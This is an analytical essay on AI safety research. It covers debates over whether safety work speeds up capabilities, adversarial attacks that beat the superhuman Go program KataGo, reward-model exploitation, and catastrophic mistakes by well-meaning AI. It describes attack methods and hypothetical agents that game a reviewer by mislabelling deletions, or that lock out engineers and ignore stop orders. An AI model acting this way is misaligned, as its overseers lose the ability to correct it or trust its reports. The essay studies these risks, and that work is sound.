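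Hendrycks thought that an OpenAI alignment team's work had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have. Google then became more competitive, and billions of dollars went into rival efforts. Another critic compared ChatGPT's effect to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argued that RLHF still had little effect on company revenues, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He expected it to matter more over time, but said that other people would certainly have developed it by then. He also expected safety research to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed it up, and because each extra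 person in a crowded field adds less than the last. He didn't defend everything done in the name of RLHF, and said that alignment research should address real alignment problems.

Both sides accept that human feedback made models more useful. They disagree about how long the rest of the field would have taken to achieve the same result, and no one can test this.

In the 2023 post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, staff of the AI safety company Conjecture disputed the idea that others would soon have done the same work. They argued that markets find good ideas quickly only under heavy competition, and that AI had little of it before ChatGPT. Their example was *chain-of-thought prompting*, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They said a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon had known the technique for years before it spread. Christiano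 doubted this history and thought the technique caught on when models became smart enough to benefit from it.

The post also argues that early progress compounds, so a small push now could bring catastrophe much closer. Rohin Shah objected that the "small" push in its graph was as much progress as everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time left. He also disputed the mathematics. Suppose that capability C grows exponentially,

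C(t) = C₀ × e^(kt),

where k is the growth rate. A discovery that multiplies capability by 1 + ε brings every later milestone forward by ln(1 + ε) / k. That is exactly the time the field would have needed to make the same advance without the discovery, and it is the same whether the discovery comes early or late.

The Conjecture staff replied that if a discovery attracts $2 billion and the sum grows by 20 per cent a year, it comes to about $12.4 billion after ten years. This is true, but it measures the gap in dollars, and the argument is about dates. Shah is right that compounding alone does not widen a head start in time. To widen it, the discovery would have to raise the growth rate, perhaps by drawing in investors who would otherwise have stayed away for years.

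The post mainly targeted deliberate work on capabilities that people justify as helpful to alignment, as its writers explained in the comments. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, but he made a similar exception for alignment researchers who push it occasionally, and with regret, as a side effect. Neither appeal is really aimed at a safety researcher who wants to stop agents from deleting databases.

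### Eighteen days

Christiano complained that people who worried about capabilities externalities rarely offered numbers. In his exchange with Hendrycks, he imagined two projects that take the same labour. One yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, and the other yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. A strict rule against externalities favours the first. Christiano preferred to score a project as

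safety progress − X × acceleration,

where X is how bad a unit of acceleration is compared with how good a unit of safety is. If each unit of capability causes one unit of acceleration, the second project is better whenever 10 − X is greater than 1, which means whenever X is below 9.

Christiano also estimated that if 10 per cent of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. Even 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities would probably speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less, since speed isn't their goal. He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

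If the effect is the full 1 per cent and superintelligence is otherwise five years away, it arrives in 5 / 1.01 years, or about 4.95 years, which is 18 days early. In exchange, a tenth of the field spends those years choosing projects for their value to safety, without rejecting any for fear of helping capabilities.

If superintelligence arrives 18 days sooner, safety researchers lose 18 days of work and everybody else loses 18 days of preparation. The freedom to study capability failures would make up for the lost research alone if it raised the researchers' output by about 1 per cent. In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano assumed that a month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good. On that assumption, 18 days of acceleration does as much harm as 180 days of safety research does good, so the freedom has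 to raise output by about 10 per cent. This still seems achievable. Christiano guessed that a rule putting 30 per cent of safety topics off limits would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30 per cent.

The same comment gives a general formula for the harm from acceleration as a share of the good that safety work does:

harm / benefit = A × B × C.

A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. B is how much they speed up capabilities compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. C is the harm of a month's acceleration divided by the benefit of a month's safety research. Christiano's guesses were 1 to 10 per cent for A, 10 per cent for B and 10 for C. With C fixed at 10, the results are:

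| | B = 10% | B = 100% | B = 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A = 1%** | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| **A = 10%** | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

The harm cancels the benefit at 100 per cent. The left-hand column uses Christiano's own guesses, and after some corrections he put the figure nearer 1 per cent. But he said that others in the safety community seemed to think B was closer to 100 per cent, and 1,000 per cent for good alignment work. One critic had argued that people worried about AI safety produce an unusual share of the field's best ideas, with human feedback as the main example. Christiano replied that AI researchers overrate clever ideas and underrate spending money on larger models. He thought that safety-minded people who had sped up progress had mostly done so on purpose, especially through OpenAI's training of GPT-3.

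B is probably higher for reliability work than for safety research in general, because unreliability is one of the main things holding AI products back. If the tenth of the field that works on safety all worked on reliability, and B were 50 per cent, progress would speed up by 5 per cent and superintelligence would arrive about 87 days early instead of 18. With C at 10, the harm would be half as large as the benefit, which is serious but not by itself a reason to stop.

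These calculations treat every day of acceleration as a pure loss. Christiano thinks some of the lost time is regained, because faster progress now uses up easy improvements, which slows progress later. He guessed that if AI looked a year more advanced today, superintelligence might come only half a year sooner. He also thinks time is more valuable close to the arrival of dangerous systems, because people will then take the risk more seriously and can study the systems that pose it. If a later year is worth twice as much as a year now, losing a year now and regaining half a year later breaks even.

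There is a little evidence against this. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replied that in its data on past technologies a large advance did not seem to slow later progress, though the work was very preliminary and used no rigorous statistics. Christiano himself thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, but that he might well change his mind in retrospect. He had long been unsure. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he had earlier told it that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations offset this, such as using AI against other existential risks.

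### When AI does part of the research

Christiano made his estimate when people still did nearly all AI research. AI now does a considerable part of it, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. Such estimates are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of private data, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

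Faster progress doesn't change the calculation much by itself. If five years of progress now takes two and a half years, a 1 per cent speed-up saves nine days instead of 18, but that is still 1 per cent of the time left.

A more reliable agent is also a better AI researcher, which could change the calculation. Suppose agents do a quarter of the research, and a single fix makes them 10 per cent more productive. Research overall would then go about 2.5 per cent faster, saving roughly 45 days over five years. These figures are invented, but they show how one good fix could exceed Christiano's estimate for the whole safety field. The faults METR found in Mythos 5 are relevant here, because an agent that misreads instructions and measures the wrong things wastes a lot of expensive experiments.

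On the other hand, alignment researchers use agents too. If the fix speeds up their work by the same 2.5 per cent, they complete as much research before superintelligence arrives as they would have without the fix. But it leaves less time for work that AI cannot speed up, such as passing laws or observing how systems behave over years of use.

The 45-day estimate also holds only if nobody else would have found the fix for five years. The Conjecture staff argued that markets miss good ideas when there is little competition, but competition in AI is now intense, and developers want reliable agents for their own research as well as for their customers. If a company would have found the same fix two months later, the safety researcher has sped up research by 2.5 per cent for only two months, which saves about a day and a half.

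This argument conflicts with another reason for leaving capability failures alone, which is that companies will soon fix them anyway. The more likely companies are to fix an error soon, the less a safety researcher can hasten superintelligence by fixing it first. A fix would bring superintelligence much closer only if it were very useful for AI research and AI companies would otherwise overlook it for years. Such fixes may exist, but companies have strong reasons to look for them. They are more likely to overlook rare errors that cost them little, and correcting those would speed up their research less.

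## The case that unexpected errors of superhuman systems are a safety problem

Some safety researchers think the rare errors that companies may overlook are dangerous in their own right, especially in a *superhuman system*. Such a system outperforms the best humans on average in some domain, which may be as narrow as one game.

Suppose the server agent has done thousands of clean-ups with fewer mistakes than any human administrator, so the company stops checking its work and gives it more servers. Then, on one server, a harmless detail of the folder layout leads it to delete the live database. Testers hadn't thought to look for this mistake because no administrator would have made it, and the company no longer had a person checking who might have stopped the command.

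A more reliable system can do more damage if nobody reviews its work. Suppose a human administrator makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 jobs, and a colleague who reviews the work catches 95 per cent of these mistakes, so one job in 20,000 goes wrong. The agent makes a serious mistake only once in every 10,000 jobs, but nobody reviews its work, so twice as many of its mistakes get through even though it is ten times as reliable. Keeping the reviewer may not solve this, because a reviewer who has approved thousands of good commands may stop reading them closely, and one who is looking for human mistakes may not recognise the agent's.

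The argument depends on a gap between average and *worst-case performance*, or how badly a system does on the inputs that suit it least. If L(x) is the loss in situation x, and D describes how often each situation normally comes up, then

average loss = E[L(x)], with x drawn from D,

worst-case loss = the maximum of L(x) over all possible x.

A system can have a tiny average loss and a terrible worst case. Testing in typical situations measures the average, which is what people usually base their trust on. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) therefore treated rare and extreme events as a safety problem alongside deliberate attacks. The board game Go provides the best-known evidence that the gap between average and worst-case performance doesn't close as systems become much better than people.

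### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, which David Wu first released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search procedure tries out continuations. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move.

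KataGo learned by *self-play*, playing huge numbers of games against itself. Each side played to win, so one might expect training to have exposed any easy way to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose KataGo for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from their games. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but could not inspect its internals, and it could make only legal moves. An adversary that lost every game would learn slowly, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions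 of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they gave it a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary's first trick was to get KataGo to pass too early. The adversary secured one corner, left a few stones in KataGo's much larger area and passed. KataGo passed too, although under the computer scoring rules it was using, those few stones meant that most of its area did not count. This adversary was trained with only 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, because two humans would have agreed that KataGo had won. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

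They next trained an adversary against the patched program. Gleave later recalled that they considered cancelling this run because it was making no progress, and continued only because they had idle chips. The adversary began to win a few days later.

This second adversary uses the *cyclic attack*. It makes a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network wrongly rates large circular groups as almost indestructible. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo had by then missed many chances to save the ring.

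| Positions KataGo searched per move | KataGo's strength | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About a top-100 European player | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Well above the best humans | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | Stronger still | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Far above the best humans | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing rule in the first two rows but not in the others. The last two figures are rough because each comes from only 50 games, but they show that more search made KataGo harder to beat without making it safe. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary searched 600 positions per move, and its training took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

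It was also weak enough at Go to lose to amateurs, even though it beat a program that beats professionals. This is the main reason to think it had found a specific weakness rather than simply learned to play better.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best human players would struggle to win 1 per cent. An experienced Go player, commenting on the post, suggested that the adversary had memorised KataGo's habits. Another program might misjudge the ring just as badly but save it by accident with a slightly different move.

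Humans adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring himself. In 2022, he beat KataGo without computer help during play. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against more programs, including Sai and FineArt.

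Although enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo for years, nobody had exploited either weakness as far as Wang and colleagues knew. In *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a July 2024 Scientific American report, Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

KataGo was trying to win every one of these games, so its losses were capability failures.

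### Attempts to repair it

Developers can fail to fix an error they know about, which weakens one argument for leaving capability failures to them. From December 2022, Wu tried to fix this one by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a player was setting up the ring. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that searched only 32 positions per move. After the team trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

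In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences more thoroughly. They wanted a program that would not make losing mistakes a human would avoid, and that no opponent could learn to beat reliably with a small amount of training.

They first attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. Then they ran nine rounds of an arms race, training KataGo against an adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. Finally, they trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo's network builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misevaluated large rings. The new program used a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board more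 directly.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some form of ring. The rings differ subtly, and humans find them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one kind did not reliably carry over to the next. Another adversary exploited an unrelated mistake to win 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when that version searched 512 positions. KataGo gave away two stones in a situation where it needed to recapture one but could not, because a rule forbade repeating a position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received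 a map of the forbidden moves.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. They think a large enough collection of attacks, or a training method that learns more from each attack, might eventually make a Go program secure.

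The vision transformer also lost, which suggests that the original type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. If a program only plays a copy of itself, and neither side tries to capture a ring, neither learns that a ring can be captured.

These results are strong evidence against the view that errors go away once developers notice them, though they don't show that this error can't be fixed. Wu was running an open-source project and wanted to preserve KataGo's ordinary strength, and a company with a large budget might have done better. But the conditions for a fix were unusually favourable, because the game is narrow, the weakness was known, and a novice could understand the remedy.

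The work also does little to hasten superintelligence. A Go program that judges rings correctly would do hardly any better against ordinary opponents. Such a repair has a small capabilities externality by the standard Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

### When one AI supervises another

Losing at Go harms nobody. Gleave and colleagues were more worried about AI systems that grade or supervise other AI systems, as many proposals for aligning AI require. If the supervisor, called a "helper AI" in their post, has blind spots, the system being trained can earn a high grade by exploiting them instead of doing the task.

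In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the supervisor is a *reward model* that predicts people's preferences. If it overrates some kind of bad answer, training will tend to find that answer even though nobody intends an attack, much as training found a way to beat the frozen KataGo. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said that developers can't run this training for long because the language model soon learns to game the scores.

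Suppose the company adds a second AI that reviews the server agent's commands, and trains the agent to get its commands approved. The reviewer is honest but mistakenly approves any deletion with "old backup" in the description. Training could then teach the agent to write "old backup" in the description of everything it deletes. The reviewer's capability failure would then have caused an alignment failure in the agent, which would be competently pursuing approval instead of what the company wanted.

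This gives even researchers who care only about alignment a reason to study some capability failures, though it applies more to failures in supervisors than in the systems they supervise. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a March 2023 essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, Gleave's group conceded that a system with good aims and exploitable weaknesses would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and fix them.

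The essay gives several alignment methods a subjective rating for the risk that the main system will exploit its supervisor, based on how able and how motivated the system would be to do so. The risk is high when the supervisor's score is the training signal, as with a reward model. It is also high for *scalable oversight*, in which AI helps people judge work too complex for them to judge alone, for example by having two AIs debate it. The risk is low to medium when a system only learns to imitate human examples, because it gains nothing by fooling anyone, but such a system doesn't get much better than the people it imitates. Tools that only inspect a finished system also rate low to medium, though developers who keep changing a system until it passes an inspection may end up selecting one that fools the inspector.

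### Whether blind spots merely make training less efficient

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to this step in the comments on the Go post. He agreed that AI systems are easy to exploit and that this matters in various ways, but he thought that for training with human feedback, this mostly meant developers would need more data.

The model under training finds a kind of answer that the reward model overrates. People review samples of the model's answers and mark down the bad ones. Developers update the reward model, which stops overrating that kind of answer, and training continues until the model finds another. On this account, the reward model only has to be roughly right about the current model's answers until the next batch of human judgements arrives, rather than withstand every possible attack. Developers also usually penalise the model for drifting far from its original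 behaviour, which limits how far it can move towards overrated answers.

Greenblatt added that the method was commercially popular, that it seemed to need less data as models improved, and that companies had a strong incentive to make it more efficient. If the model did exploit the reward model, he expected the product to be somewhat less useful but not dangerous.

Gleave accepted much of this, agreeing that for ordinary human feedback, with people continually checking the results, the problem is one of efficiency. But he thought the loss of efficiency could be enormous. Suppose tricks are combinations of 20 features, each present or absent. A reward model that learns to ignore one feature at a time needs 20 corrections, while one that has to see every combination needs 2²⁰, or about a million. Gleave did not use these numbers, but he feared this kind of difference, exponential instead of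 linear. He also saw no reason for the corrections in human feedback to work better than deliberate training against attacks, which had left models vulnerable.

The process also depends on people recognising a bad answer. That was easy in Go, where even a novice can see that the ring is in danger. Scalable oversight is meant for work that people can't judge, so a trick that fools the AI supervisor may fool people too.

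When Greenblatt pressed him, Gleave said he was mainly worried about something else. Each time training rewards bad behaviour, it may strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers. If developers later discover the behaviour and penalise it, training might remove that part or might just make it better at avoiding detection. Gleave suggested that whenever developers catch the model exploiting the reward model, they go back to an earlier saved version, correct the reward model and repeat the training, so that the final model has never been rewarded for the exploit. He expected this to be much slower than the usual method.

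The Go defences partly support both of them. Every round of the arms race produced a KataGo that soon beat its latest attacker more than 95 per cent of the time, which is all Greenblatt's account requires. But after nine rounds, KataGo still could not withstand the next attacker. So the objection is strong while people can keep checking and no single mistake is disastrous. Greenblatt said he had been assuming low stakes, and he thought it was generally good to train systems against attacks when the stakes were high. Neither had evidence about whether rewarding a trick makes a model harder to correct later, so their main disagreement remained open.

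### Errors that nobody provokes

In the Go experiments, a program found KataGo's weakness by playing a huge number of games against it. No opponent was searching for weaknesses in the server agent from the opening example.

For accidental errors, the important quantity is b, the chance that ordinary use leads the system into a blind spot. In Go, b seems to have been tiny. Gleave and colleagues note that large circular groups rarely occur in human games, and KataGo had years of heavy use before anyone was known to exploit them. The adversary raised b from almost nothing to nearly 1. Its win rates therefore measure how badly KataGo plays in a blind spot and how reliably an opponent can lead it into one, but give almost no information about how often KataGo would blunder without an adversary.

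A tiny b is good for most uses, although a system that takes enough actions will still fail sometimes. But b can rise without any malice, because positions that the system handles badly may be rare in one setting and common in another. A company that moves an agent to a new kind of server has no record of which positions those are. A system that plans by choosing the option it rates highest will also tend to choose options it overrates, so its planning can lead it towards its blind spots.

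Some direct evidence of unprovoked errors comes from outside Go. The FAR.AI essay mentions ordinary, unaltered photographs that many different image classifiers get wrong. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied set of situations in which a game-playing agent does badly. It does this without training an opponent or relying on how the agent works inside, so it is faster than the attack on KataGo. Such a search can reveal situations that could cause accidents, but someone still has to estimate how often each would come up.

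The transfer between Go programs also matters for accidents, because companies often guard against errors by having a second system check the first. If each system misses one dangerous command in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss only one in a million. If they miss the same commands, one in 1,000 still gets through. Several separately developed Go programs misjudged the same rings of stones, so the errors of AI systems from different developers may not be fully independent.

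### From Go to general-purpose systems

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. There are reasons to expect a general-purpose system to do better. A novice who is told that rings can be captured will start watching for them, but KataGo can't process verbal advice and had to learn about rings from examples. A language model can read a warning, work through a problem in words or ask for help. KataGo is also very small by current standards. One commenter on the Go post guessed that such programs might need about a thousand times as many parameters to lose most of their weaknesses.

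The evidence from other systems in the FAR.AI essay is mixed. Pre-training image classifiers on more data makes them harder to fool. But in 2022, after almost a decade of work, a leading defence could guarantee correct answers on only 77.8 per cent of standard test images when an attacker could make minute changes to them. With changes three times as large, still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6 per cent. The best classifiers without such guarantees got 91 per cent right on unaltered images. Language models of the time could also still be exploited after considerable training against attacks.

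Those language models were far weaker than people at many tasks, so their failures can't show what happens when a general system becomes superhuman. The Go programs were superhuman but not general. The FAR.AI essay allowed that a system with both properties might be naturally robust, even though neither property is enough alone. It also said humans might have similar blind spots, which are harder to find because nobody can run millions of experiments on a frozen copy of a person.

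Current models are much more capable than the ones in these studies, but that doesn't show how their reliability has changed. Even a very high average score is not enough evidence of reliability for this argument. Tseng and colleagues recommend systematic robustness tests in each domain where AI is beginning to surpass people. Tests comparable to the Go experiments would have to give an attacker time to search for failures, then train a new attacker after every repair.

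## The case that a well-meaning AI could still make a catastrophic mistake

A blind spot can make a Go program lose a game, but a more powerful AI could make a mistake that nobody gets to learn from. Paul Christiano accepts that this could happen even with an AI that is aligned in his narrow sense, meaning it tries to do what its operator wants. His list of mistakes such an AI might make includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. In a discussion with Wei Dai, he added that an AI could even kill everyone by mistake while trying to help. He thought any sensible definition of alignment would leave this possible.

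Completely ruling out a catastrophic mistake would take a perfect understanding of physics and of every moral fact that might matter. A well-meaning AI could run an experiment that is harmless according to all its theories, and the theories could be wrong. Christiano counts preventing such mistakes as part of "AI safety" but not "alignment", so he doesn't deny that safety researchers could reasonably study them. He and his critics disagree about how likely the mistakes are, and about whether work on preventing them can wait until people have built well-meaning AI.

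### A competent plan based on a false belief

Rohin Shah expected a well-meaning system's incompetence to cause mostly small problems. This is plausible if incompetence makes the system clumsy, but a system can be very good at planning and still be bad at working out what is true. Suppose the server agent wrongly concludes that an intruder has taken over the engineers' accounts. To protect the company, it might then lock the engineers out, ignore their orders to stop, and destroy backups it thinks the intruder has altered.

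Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, made the general point in a comment on Christiano's definition. An agent with good intentions and flawed reasoning could produce an elaborate plan that is disastrous for its user. Her example is much stranger than the intruder:

1. Alpha, a well-meaning AI, works out what kind of world it is in by weighing different hypotheses.
2. Beta, a malicious superintelligence somewhere else, can simulate situations like Alpha's. In the simulations, the user really would approve of some drastic and irreversible act.
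3. Alpha can't tell whether it is in a simulation, and its way of weighing hypotheses leads it to believe that it is.
4. Alpha carries out the act. It is actually in the real world, and the act serves Beta's goals.

People who study this scenario call it an *acausal attack*, because Beta never has to make contact with Alpha's world.

Shah agreed that this could happen in theory but said it would surprise him, especially if developers had trained Alpha to be *corrigible*, which roughly means keeping people informed and accepting their corrections. If Alpha can predict that its user would forbid the act and does it anyway, it is not corrigible and hardly counts as trying to help. Kosoy replied that Alpha may be unable to predict a refusal, because the user would say yes in the world Alpha believes it is in. The real user might also say yes because someone or something is manipulating them,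 and Alpha's false beliefs prevent it from stopping the manipulation.

Shah also doubted that the scenario was likely. The first very capable AIs might never think about simulations, or Beta might be unable to make the hypothesis convincing enough. He saw no argument that the scenario was more likely than an AI pursuing a goal its developers didn't want. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the loss would be enormous and the solution may take a long time to find.

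Shah compared the choice of research to a guessing game. Someone tosses a fair coin 21 times out of sight, and a player has to say whether heads or tails came up more often. The player can easily build a machine, which Shah likened to intent alignment, that reports each toss with a 1 per cent chance of error. A perfect machine is much harder to build, and the player has only a 50 per cent chance of finishing it in time. With the easy machine, the player is right about 97 per cent of the time, because one or two errors rarely change the majority. A player who works only on the perfect machine is right 75 per cent of the time, counting lucky guesses when it isn't ready.

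The analogy is a good argument for working on intent alignment first. But a player who attempts both machines is right about 98 per cent of the time, which halves the remaining errors. If those errors are catastrophes, some researchers should probably work on the hard machine too.

Kosoy's version of the hard machine is a mathematical guarantee. Researchers would specify how the AI learns from its user, state their assumptions about the world, and prove a limit on the AI's *regret*:

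regret = expected value of the best possible policy − expected value of the AI's policy.

The expectations are averages over the possible worlds, weighted by how probable each world is under the assumptions. Kosoy would choose assumptions that make certain cautious actions safe in the short term, such as asking the user simple questions. Beta then couldn't use a false hypothesis to make Alpha act without asking.

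Shah objected that everything depended on the assumptions. For example, engineers who had never thought of resonance might prove that a bridge could withstand wind and traffic, and it would still shake itself apart. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the equations of motion whether or not anyone has thought of it, so a good theory can reveal failures that nobody listed in advance. She also argued that theory matters more when trial and error is too expensive, as it is for a spacecraft going to Mars. Her argument works for failures that follow from true assumptions, but a proof doesn't protect against false assumptions.

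### Mistakes about what people value

An AI can also have its facts right but be wrong about what matters. Christiano and Dai discussed *mindcrime*, in which an AI simulates people in so much detail that the simulated people can suffer. Suppose an AI runs such a simulation while solving a problem for a user who never thought to forbid it, and the simulated people suffer. Christiano said that the AI has made a moral error but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what the user wanted.

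Dai worried more about what well-meaning AI might do to people's judgement. AI systems often fail in situations unlike those they trained on, and he saw no reason to think human values are different. An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might offer pleasures some people can't resist, like stronger versions of today's video games and social media. Even an AI that sincerely looks for ways to improve the world might find options that people wrongly rate as excellent, much as training can find answers that a reward model overrates.

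People might also ask an AI to help them think about ethics. If it produces many arguments and keeps the ones its users find convincing, it will tend to keep some that are persuasive but wrong. One defender of putting intent first hoped that AI could recognise philosophy designed to persuade, or could at least present the counterarguments just as persuasively. The other side asked how anyone would train an AI to distinguish such philosophy from a correct argument that is also very persuasive. Developers would need reliably labelled examples, but philosophers disagree about the labels.

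Shah's main reply was that a well-motivated AI would avoid irreversible actions in the meantime, but Dai doubted that it could recognise them, because what counts as irreversible depends heavily on a person's values. He gave the example of a *negative utilitarian*, someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Such a person might think they should spend everything they have on preventing space colonisation, because it could spread suffering. They would then see a year spent on anything else as an irreversible loss, even if every object ended the year where it started.

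Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, thought an AI could avoid high-impact actions without knowing what people value. His method penalises an action for changing how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals, which can be simple or even random:

penalty for action a = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is how well the AI could achieve goal i after taking action a. Deleting a live database would change its ability to achieve many possible goals, so the penalty would be large even if nobody had told the AI that customer records matter. Turner said he had experimental results to support this, though he had not yet published them. The method seems promising for physical destruction. A wrong moral argument may be harder to catch, because an AI can change somebody's mind without changing much else.

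Shah also suggested giving AI new responsibilities gradually, with people deliberating for a long time before they approve anything with a large impact. He acknowledged that much depends on those people, and was very pessimistic that an AI would help its operators resolve difficult philosophical questions if they didn't think they needed to. Dai objected that if people can coordinate well enough to hold back risky uses of AI, they could also delay AI until somebody solves the problem of motivation, which would make that problem less urgent too. Shah thought it was easier to agree on limits before a technology exists than to interrupt development that is already under way. Dai asked whether, by the same reasoning, one would once have expected people to agree not to develop AI.

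Christiano ranked these problems below misalignment because of a rough calculation. In 2018, he put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 years at more than one in three, and thought misalignment would destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value in that case. This gives

(1/3 × 20%) / 20 years ≈ 0.3% of the future's value per year.

He described the ranking as dependent on the facts and said he would support people who worked on the problems he ranked lower.

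### Mistakes in building the next AI

An AI that harms people by mistake may still accept correction. But if its mistake is to build a more powerful AI that doesn't mean well, the new system may not accept correction, and the original may be unable to stop it. Shah recognised this as a way for well-meaning AI to cause human extinction, though he thought it unlikely.

Dai described how a well-meaning AI might make a catastrophic mistake. Suppose developers build an AI that accurately imitates a person who wants to help. It isn't very capable, so they connect it to an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that causes the oracle to work against human interests, and the oracle destroys the world. Christiano considered the oracle unaligned when it gets such questions, and the combined system unaligned too, although the imitation was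 trying to help throughout.

Human developers are in a similar position, since most of them mean well and are trying to build something more capable than themselves. An earlier dispute concerned how bad developers' mistakes could be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was trying to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, work it called *highly reliable agent design*. Part of this work was on how an agent can reason reliably about a more powerful agent that it cannot simulate, as any careful builder of a successor must.

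In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, set out the case for this research as he understood it. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed versions, and fell back on a simple one. In that version, people won't be able to intervene once some advanced AI systems become capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. Designers should therefore understand what they are building before they build it.

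Dewey agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave only a 20 per cent chance that MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming it matured while little other alignment work was done. He doubted that its theories would fit the first advanced systems, and few AI researchers had taken up the research. He lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent when he took other alignment research into account.

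He instead favoured training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. To reach a very harmful decision, such a system would have to go through a series of steps that humans endorse. It could also learn to check with people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that the AI doesn't need a perfect model of human preferences, because even a vague one is enough to know that people don't want it to kill them. An AI that starts roughly right will ask its user what to do, and the answers will gradually correct it.

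Nate Soares replied for MIRI that he worried about mistakes that look small early in the design process but later make a system very hard to align. He compared them to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. But he also said that a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working. He thought another likely result was misalignment so obvious that developers would know not to use the system.

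This reply makes catastrophe seem less likely than the simple case suggests. The dangerous mistakes are those that leave a system working well and looking safe. Dewey expected some informative failures to appear early enough for researchers to learn from them, but was fairly sure that others would appear only in very capable systems.

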